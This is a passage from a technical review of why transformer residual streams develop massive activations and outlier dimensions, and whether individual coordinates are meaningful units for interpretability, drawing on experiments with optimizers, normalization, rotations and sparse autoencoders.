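where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If 1,000 tokens each give half their attention to the first one, and their gradients share a component of length 1, the first token's value receives a gradient of length 500 from that component alone. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

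RMSNorm passes back less of the gradient when its input vector is long, so Chen and colleagues conclude that a long first-token vector protects earlier layers from this large gradient.

They tested this by weakening the gradient with another method, V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by $r/(r+C)$, where $r$ is its squared length and $C$ is a learned constant. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale reduces their values and most of the gradient passing through them. In a 300-million-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average of other early tokens to 5.6 times. Its stream vector became much shorter, but the attention sinks remained.

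In a control experiment that changed the gradients but not the computed values, the first token's vector also became shorter and substantial sinks remained. This result is more informative because the control model can represent exactly the same functions as the ordinary one. The usefulness of a constant key therefore can't fully explain the massive activations, and how gradients reach the weights must also matter.

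However, the theory explains why a long vector helps but not how training produces one, since gradient descent lowers the loss rather than the size of gradients. The geometry of RMSNorm may provide a mechanism. Its output doesn't depend on the length of its input vector, so the gradient with respect to that vector is perpendicular to it, and a perpendicular step always lengthens a vector slightly. Larger gradients could then cause faster growth, at least under an optimizer that doesn't normalize their size.

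Chen and colleagues measured the lengths of vectors, not how much of each vector lay in single coordinates. They used the same optimizer for the ordinary and modified models, and they list the optimizer among the factors their analysis doesn't rule out.

### Blocks that ignore the large coordinates

A massive activation typically lasts through most of the network, although any later block could subtract it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to read-blindness, meaning that the matrices that read from the stream give little weight to the large coordinates. The matrices that write to the stream don't have this bias, so blocks keep adding to coordinates that barely affect their computations.

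They score how blind a matrix is to each coordinate from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the average. In their Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, the large coordinates typically scored 0.75 in the value matrix of the blindest layer, meaning their weights had a third of the average squared length. The key matrices scored only about 0.55, which fits the idea that attention uses the large vector to recognize the first token. However, a second measure, based on the directions that a matrix maps nearly to zero, did find strong blindness in the key matrices, so it is uncertain how blind they are.

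They then trained versions of the model in which one kind of reading matrix couldn't become blind. Keeping the value matrix orthogonal during training lowered the largest activation only from about 2,270 to 2,120. Freezing the MLP's input matrices as random orthogonal ones lowered it to 681, but left 11 large coordinates, compared with 10 originally. In each case the other reading matrices stayed blind. No single pathway is necessary for massive activations.

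Read-blindness also relates to Adam, because it could explain why the weights that write to a large coordinate receive small gradients. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated that one further AdamW step on the trained model would enlarge the massive activations in every layer while hardly changing matched ordinary coordinates. Most of the increase would come from Adam's stored averages and little from the new gradient, while weight decay would counteract it.

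This agrees with the forces McClendon and colleagues measured in Pythia, but it also concerns coordinates that were already large. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues didn't compare optimizers, so their results don't show whether insensitivity to single coordinates would develop without Adam. Under a rotation-equivariant optimizer, blocks could become insensitive to a direction spread over all the coordinates.

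### A stream split in two

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether outliers arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. It uses a modified transformer with two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from the first, while the second only accumulates material from the first and supplies the final predictions. If the double role caused the outliers, the second stream shouldn't have any.

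The second stream did have outliers, at both 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, its largest coordinate was on average 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 in an ordinary transformer. That coordinate was also 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, and a stronger penalty on copying material into the second stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the large first-token value.

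Alternatively, the second stream may have inherited its outlier from the first. It receives a transformed copy of the first stream, and the transformation starts out as the identity, so a large coordinate in the first stream passes into the second unless training removes it. Coordinate 22 was the largest in both streams, which fits this explanation. The design also has a separate gate for each coordinate, which could favour the axes just as separate normalization gains do. The experiment used one training run per setup and did not vary the optimizer, so it provides little evidence about what aligns the outlier with a coordinate.

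### Length and alignment

These results suggest that the task and the architecture may determine whether some tokens have a very long vector, or whether all tokens share a strong component. The optimizer or the separate gains may then determine whether that length is concentrated in a few coordinates.

The results with SOAP, and with OrthoAdam where it removed the outliers, support this view because long or shared components seemed to remain without lining up with coordinates. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the length changed while the optimizer stayed the same.

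In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the modified softmax that lets heads attend to nothing removed most attention sinks and greatly lowered kurtosis at the first token, but not at the others. One would expect this if sinks promote a long first-token vector while Adam aligns large components wherever they occur. Liang and colleagues report that a similar change to a small image model lowered the peak activation from 1,556 to 811.

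Outliers also occur without softmax. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen model with one that uses linear attention, which has no softmax. The linear model's weights had lighter tails, but its activations still had local spikes, some of them from the gates that control how much past information the model keeps. Dong and colleagues also found that large values moved between coordinates early in training and later stayed in a few fixed ones. The models differed in more than their attention, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much softmax contributes.

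Two results show that length and alignment are not entirely separate. In Guo and colleagues' three-layer transformer, replacing Adam with SGD prevented the long first-token vector even though softmax and the attention sinks remained, so the optimizer can affect length as well as alignment. Although OrthoAdam changed Adam's axes, kurtosis at the first token stayed high with ordinary softmax.

The explanation is also less complete for outlier dimensions than for massive activations. Attention sinks and the gradients that collect at them help explain why the first token has a long vector, but outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, and Kaul and colleagues' models kept these dimensions after the sinks had gone. Most tokens must therefore share some other strong component for Adam to align, and none of these experiments identifies its source.

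## Whether the coordinates are meaningful units for interpretability

Even if training favours the coordinate axes of the residual stream, single coordinates may not be meaningful. The argument for reading the stream one coordinate at a time, as researchers often do with the neurons inside an MLP block, assumes that the unusual values Adam gives some coordinates serve a purpose.

Only the first step has good support. The large coordinates are few, their values hardly depend on the text, and models trained without them perform as well. In several models they make common words more likely, but a model could do this along a direction that isn't a coordinate. Comparisons of the other coordinates with random directions have found little or no difference.

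### A few coordinates out of thousands

Even by Elhage and colleagues' lenient count, fewer than 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer ever had an outlier value. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. The last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, always less than 1% of the layer's coordinates.

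High kurtosis is therefore weak evidence about most of the stream. If one outlier among 1,000 otherwise normally distributed coordinates raises the kurtosis, removing it returns the kurtosis to 3. The remaining 999 could be as arbitrary as one would expect from the architecture. They may not be entirely arbitrary, since de Varda and colleagues found that coordinates tend slightly to recur across models, but that effect is much smaller than the outliers would lead one to expect.

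### What a nearly constant value can do

Kaul and colleagues suspect that the large coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. McClendon and colleagues found that a model's sink token had the same three largest coordinates in ten unrelated passages.

A coordinate that hardly varies gives later blocks little information about the text, but it can still affect the output. The model scores each next token by multiplying the final normalized stream by the output matrix. If $x_7$ is coordinate 7 of that stream and $u_{i,7}$ is the corresponding matrix entry for token $i$, the coordinate adds $x_7u_{i,7}$ to the token's score. When $x_7$ is nearly constant, the coordinate acts as a nearly fixed bias on each token's score, raising some scores and lowering others.

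Macocco and colleagues found such a bonus in five of their eight models. They set all the outlier dimensions in the last layer to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They also counted how many different tokens it predicted over the 50,000 fragments.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens without them |
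|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

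Zeroing a similar number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made predictions more varied, because the models relied less on common words. Keeping only the outlier dimensions had the opposite effect, with Pythia-12b predicting "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments.

The bonus from the outlier dimensions barely depends on context. When Pythia-12b predicted "States", its outlier dimensions favoured "the" about as strongly as when it predicted "the", but the other coordinates outweighed them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions act like a constant term.

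This is the best evidence that outlier dimensions do something recognizable, but the pattern didn't hold in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores roughly cancelled out, and StableLM-2-12B predicted fewer different tokens without them, not more. Macocco and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which BERT predicted frequent tokens more often after researchers removed its extreme dimensions. The two studies used different kinds of model and different definitions of an outlier.

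The evidence also doesn't show that a model needs large coordinates to favour common words. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12b had only one outlier dimension, yet it already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often. Many outlier dimensions appeared only at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and removing them started to matter after that.

The random coordinates are a limited control, because setting a small value to zero disturbs the stream much less than zeroing a large one. A better test would replace each outlier value with that coordinate's average. This would keep the constant bonus and remove only the variation, so any loss of accuracy would show how much the coordinate's response to the text matters. Most of these coordinates were also not outliers in earlier layers, so the result doesn't explain what large values do in the middle of the network.

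### The history of coordinate 275

A GPT-2-scale model trained with code from the modded-nanogpt project gives an unusually detailed example. By training step 600, coordinate 275 of the 768 in its residual stream had become a signal of uncertainty. If the whole normalized stream lay along the negative side of that coordinate, the model would assign each token a probability close to its frequency in the training text, whatever the context. Neurons could push the coordinate down when the context was ambiguous and up when they detected something specific.

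Coordinate 275 seems to have gained its role by chance. The token for "the" makes up 3.36% of the training text, and the most extreme entry in its random initial embedding was −3.72, at this coordinate. On the first step, tokens that often follow "the" received lower output weights for the coordinate. These tokens tend to be common, so MLP neurons could improve many predictions at once by pushing the coordinate further down. By the second step they were doing so for 98% of inputs, which strengthened the pattern for the next step.

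The published account of this run doesn't name the optimizer. The modded-nanogpt code normally uses Muon for the matrices inside the blocks and Adam for the embeddings and the output matrix. If this run did the same, Adam trained the output weights where the feedback loop began.

The initial accident probably doesn't fully explain why a single coordinate took on so much of the role. The entry of −3.72 accounts for only about 1.8% of the squared length of a typical embedding. A plain gradient step would have moved the output weights along the whole embedding, not mainly along coordinate 275.

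The same study illustrates this with a small model that had only two coordinates and was trained with SGD to predict digits. From random starting values, the model spread the common pattern over both coordinates. The pattern settled on the first coordinate only when that coordinate started at 10 for every input. SGD followed the strongest shared direction, which the experimenter had placed on an axis by choosing that starting value.

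Even in the larger model, the uncertainty signal was spread over several coordinates. The direction that best reproduced the overall token frequencies had about half its weight on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on 360 and 573. Its loss was 7.73, close to the best possible 7.66 and far below the 10.8 of a uniform guess.

The three coordinates differed somewhat in content. Coordinate 360 favoured tokens that start a document, while 573 favoured tokens that continue a word. This is some of the most direct evidence that individual large coordinates can have distinct roles, but it comes from the first 600 steps of one run. It also lacks a comparison with other directions in the space the three coordinates span, so a mixture of 360 and 573 might be equally easy to interpret.

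### Different coordinates in different runs

McClendon and colleagues compared the three largest coordinates of the sink token in models that differed only in their random seed.

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
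| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The Pythia models had none of these coordinates in common. Three random sets of three coordinates out of 1,024 would have no overlap about 97% of the time, so this is the expected result if the coordinates are random. The smaller models shared coordinate 399. About 2% of such pairs would share a coordinate by chance, so this single overlap is weak evidence that some coordinates are more likely than others.

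Because a coordinate's role varies with the training seed, an analyst who works out what coordinate 357 does in one training run of Pythia-410m learns nothing about coordinate 357 in a run with a different seed. The coordinate may still be meaningful within the first run. The positions of MLP neurons also change with the seed, and some of those neurons are still easy to interpret.

A more serious problem with interpreting these coordinates individually is that they are partly interchangeable, so testing one at a time can greatly underestimate their combined effect. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m's training, McClendon and colleagues removed three coordinates that would later be among the largest. Removing each one separately reduced attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

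### Comparisons with random directions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) tested whether coordinates are easier to interpret than random directions in small Pythia models. For each coordinate or direction, GPT-4 read passages where its value was high and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the values on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

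By this measure, coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. Both scored well below the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. The autoencoder's advantage was greatest in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last.

One autoencoder feature, for example, responded almost only to apostrophes and similar punctuation. The stream coordinate that best represented them, number 21, also had many apostrophes among its highest values, but its middle and lower values occurred with many unrelated tokens. Reading only the top examples would have made this coordinate look much more specific than it was.

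The comparison used only 150 features of each kind, small models and an automated score that misses some patterns, so it could have failed to detect a modest advantage for coordinates. Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) extracts sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but compares them with MLP neurons, not stream coordinates.

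*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, seems more favourable to coordinates. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular variable, such as a city's continent. The test copies that part from one prompt's activations into another's and checks whether the output changes as it should. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers.

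| Variable | Learned directions | Selected coordinates | Selected principal components | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |

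Selected coordinates usually did better than selected autoencoder features or principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most). The benchmark paper concludes that coordinates can be useful units of analysis, but that directions not aligned with them are generally better, since learned directions scored highest. The method that learned them had an advantage because it could fit its directions to the variable, while the others could only choose from a fixed list.

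The benchmark doesn't show that the standard axes are special. It selects sets of coordinates, and a large enough set can capture much of a variable even if no single coordinate represents it. The benchmark also lacks a comparison that applies the same selection procedure after a random rotation. If the rotated coordinates scored equally well, the good results would come from having thousands of perpendicular directions to choose from.

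Autoencoder features that line up with large coordinates are another kind of evidence. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence of such features but give no details. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for the feature most active on an apostrophe, the top result read mainly from an outlier dimension.

One would expect this alignment even if the coordinate had no interesting content. An autoencoder's training penalizes squared error, so reproducing a very large value matters more than reproducing many small ones. The autoencoder that Cunningham and colleagues used also had no constant term in its output, so it could reproduce a value that is always large only by keeping one or more features active nearly all the time.

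### Rotating the outliers away

If we randomly rotate the residual stream of a trained model with a single normalization gain and adjust all the matrices to match, the large coordinates disappear and the kurtosis falls to 3. Elhage and colleagues carried out such a rotation and confirmed that the model still makes the same predictions, apart from rounding error.

It has lost nothing that it computes. If coordinate 275 used to signal uncertainty, a direction in the rotated stream now does. Write $e_{275}$ for the vector with a 1 at coordinate 275 and zeros elsewhere. Then

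$$(Re_{275})\cdot(Rx)=e_{275}^\top R^\top R\,x=x_{275},$$

so anyone who knows $R$ can still read off exactly the same signal. Everything true about the role of coordinate 275 is now true of the direction $Re_{275}$.

A rotation could also create outliers without adding anything to what the model represents. Suppose the token vectors of a model trained with SGD share a component of length 30, spread over 1,000 coordinates. A suitable rotation would place the whole component on coordinate 7, giving the model an outlier dimension and a kurtosis of over 200.

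The direction is therefore part of what the model computes, but its alignment with a coordinate reflects how the model stores its weights. Alignment still increases the error from simple 8-bit rounding, and further training with Adam would proceed differently in the rotated model. It can also help an analyst notice a strong shared component, which is much easier to see on one coordinate than spread over a thousand. But the analyst has to work out what the component means from how it responds to text and how it affects the output.

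Kurtosis, the largest coordinate and the number of values above 6 depend on the axes, so rotation can change them, but it preserves the angles between token vectors and the effect of removing a given direction. Rotating XLNet's vectors would therefore leave its distorted cosine similarities unchanged, even though a single coordinate supplies nearly all of the average cosine. The distortion comes from a large component that all the vectors share.

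### Privilege without fixed axes

Some recent work uses "privileged" for directions that matter to the model's function, whether or not they align with the coordinates. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda starts with the output matrix's row for the token the model will predict. He removes this direction from the stream and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them between prompts.

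On 224 short questions, the most variable group had an effective size of about four dimensions, with no clear relation to stream width between 2,880 and 8,192. To test what the groups do, Guda scrambled each one with a fixed rotation at every step of text generation. Scrambling the most variable group first changed the output at token 1.17 on average and led to a different kind of response in 42.3% of cases. When Guda scrambled 12 random dimensions instead, the output first changed at token 23 on average, and the kind of response changed in 1.5% of cases.

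These results suggest that a small part of the stream strongly affects how a response begins. It is less clear whether the predicted token makes a good reference point, because the random dimensions probably contained much less variation, so scrambling them would have moved the vector less. The predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variation, which Guda considers striking. However, two random directions in a stream of 4,096 coordinates are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so these angles are slightly smaller than chance would give.

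This kind of privilege is independent of the coordinate axes. Rotating a model would also rotate its output directions and directions of greatest variation, so all of Guda's measurements would stay the same. A model trained with SGD could have the same structure without any outlier dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is also about function. It compares a narrow set of representations in language models to the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words.

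Guda asks what researchers should require before calling part of the stream privileged. At a minimum, they should name the alternative they compare it with. For coordinates, this is a random set of axes, and for a group of important directions, it is another group of the same size with a similar amount of variation.

### A version of the claim that holds

*Scaling Monosemanticity* still describes the residual stream as having no privileged basis "to first approximation". The following version is more exact:

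*The transformer architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of perpendicular axes for the residual stream, once any separate normalization gains have been moved into the neighbouring matrices. Training can still make a few coordinates statistically unusual, and usually does with Adam. That alone doesn't make those coordinates, or the others, better units of meaning than other directions.*

A particular coordinate can still turn out to have a clear role, but someone has to show that it does.

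Before interpreting a coordinate, an analyst should compare it with random directions under the same procedure. If the coordinate is the best match for apostrophes out of 4,096, it should be compared with the best of 4,096 random directions, because the best of so many candidates will look fairly good by chance. It also helps to look at the coordinate's whole range of values, not only the highest, and to check whether it varies with the text or just has a large average. The result may not hold in other layers, and in a model trained from another seed, the analyst will have to search again for a coordinate with the same role.

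A coordinate's raw size is a poor guide to its importance. The next block receives the value only after normalization, where a low gain can shrink it, and the block's weights can reduce its effect further.

Averaging over tokens can also make a coordinate look like an outlier dimension when it is large at only one token. For example, a coordinate that is 3,000 at the first of 100 tokens and near zero at the other 99 has an average of about 30. Reporting the first token separately avoids this mistake.

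Averaging over coordinates can be just as misleading. When one coordinate is 30 and the other 999 are standard normal, the large one supplies about 47% of the squared length. A method that reproduced only that coordinate would appear to explain nearly half of the activations. Subtracting each coordinate's average over many tokens before scoring the method would show how much of the variation it captures.
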